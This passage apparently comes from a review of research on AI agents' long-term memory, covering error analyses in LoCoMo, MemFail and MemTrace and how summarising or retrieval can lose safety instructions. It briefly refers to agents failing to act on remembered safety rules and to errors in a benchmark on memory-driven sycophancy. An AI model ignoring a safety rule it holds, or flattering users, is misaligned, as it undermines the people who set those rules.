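Their error analysis has a similar problem. Retrieval failures affected 11–46% of all questions, while in 4–8% the model had a relevant record and still answered wrongly. But the retrieval failures include cases in which the stored record lacked the necessary detail, which is a failure of writing or storage. The study also used only one answering model, and language models judged the answers. Rathi and colleagues cite an audit that found wrong reference answers for 99 of the 1,540 questions. Those errors apply to all nine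 combinations, so they probably don't explain the 20-point difference, but they are a reason not to read much into the smaller differences.

The results may not predict how an agent treats a safety lesson, which it has to recall unprompted and put ahead of another task. In LoCoMo, the question prompts the search, and after finding the right record, the model only has to answer. For safety lessons, a different link could be the weakest. Many of the failures that Zhou and colleagues recorded, and most of the errors in *MemSyco-Bench*, occurred when the model already had the relevant memory.

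*MemFail*, from May 2026, separates writing from retrieval more carefully. For each necessary memory, a language model checks in order whether any trace of it is in the store, whether the important details survived, whether the search returned it, and whether the answering model used it. *MemFail* assigns the error to the first check that fails. Five sets of questions test different stages of this process in four memory systems.

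Questions that depended on several separate facts mostly revealed retrieval failures, while long descriptions and scattered conditions mostly revealed summarising failures. For example, one character builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10, but the stored notes left out the number. Summarising could similarly turn "Ask before changing anything" into "the user is careful about changes".

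Storing every conversation word for word removed the summarising errors but made retrieval worse when an answer needed several scattered facts. Using a stronger model inside the memory system usually didn't help. Returning more records helped when retrieval was the main problem, but made little difference when summaries had already lost the details. It also introduced a new error. When asked about a person the system knew nothing about, the model sometimes answered with someone else's habits.

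People agreed with the automatic judge on 98.4% of 364 classifications. None of them was a case in which the model had the right memory and failed to use it, so the check doesn't show how well the judge recognises that error. The judge must recognise it to tell whether an agent ignored a safety rule or never received it.

In *MemTrace*, also published in May, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trace a failure back to a single operation. Their software records every step that creates, changes, retrieves or uses a piece of memory. They then look for the earliest faulty step whose correction would have led to the right answer, assuming that everything after it worked perfectly. Suppose a clean-up in May merged the billing rule into a vague note, and a search in June then missed the note. The fault would be the merge. But repairing the merge might not save the tables, because the real search could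 still fail.

Annotators labelled 160 failures, 40 from each of four systems. Where a system tended to fail depended on its design. Mem0, which extracts facts and updates them, often failed while building its memory. A system that stored raw text had no such errors but often failed at retrieval. All four systems sometimes answered wrongly even with the right evidence in context. While collecting these cases, the annotators excluded another 70 apparent failures because the benchmark's answer or the automatic judge was wrong. A team whose agent fails a carry-over test should therefore first check the test's expected answer and its grading.

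Finding the cause automatically is still unreliable. The best methods identified the correct type of error in 54% of cases and the exact operation in 46%. On average, the main method took four to five minutes and used almost two million tokens per failure. An engineer still needs to check its diagnosis against the logs.

Even so, imperfect diagnoses can guide repairs. Deng and colleagues used theirs to choose which of Mem0's internal prompts to rewrite, and Mem0's LoCoMo score rose from 59.1% to 66.7% over three rounds. When they rewrote prompts without first locating the faults, the score fell to 44.7%.
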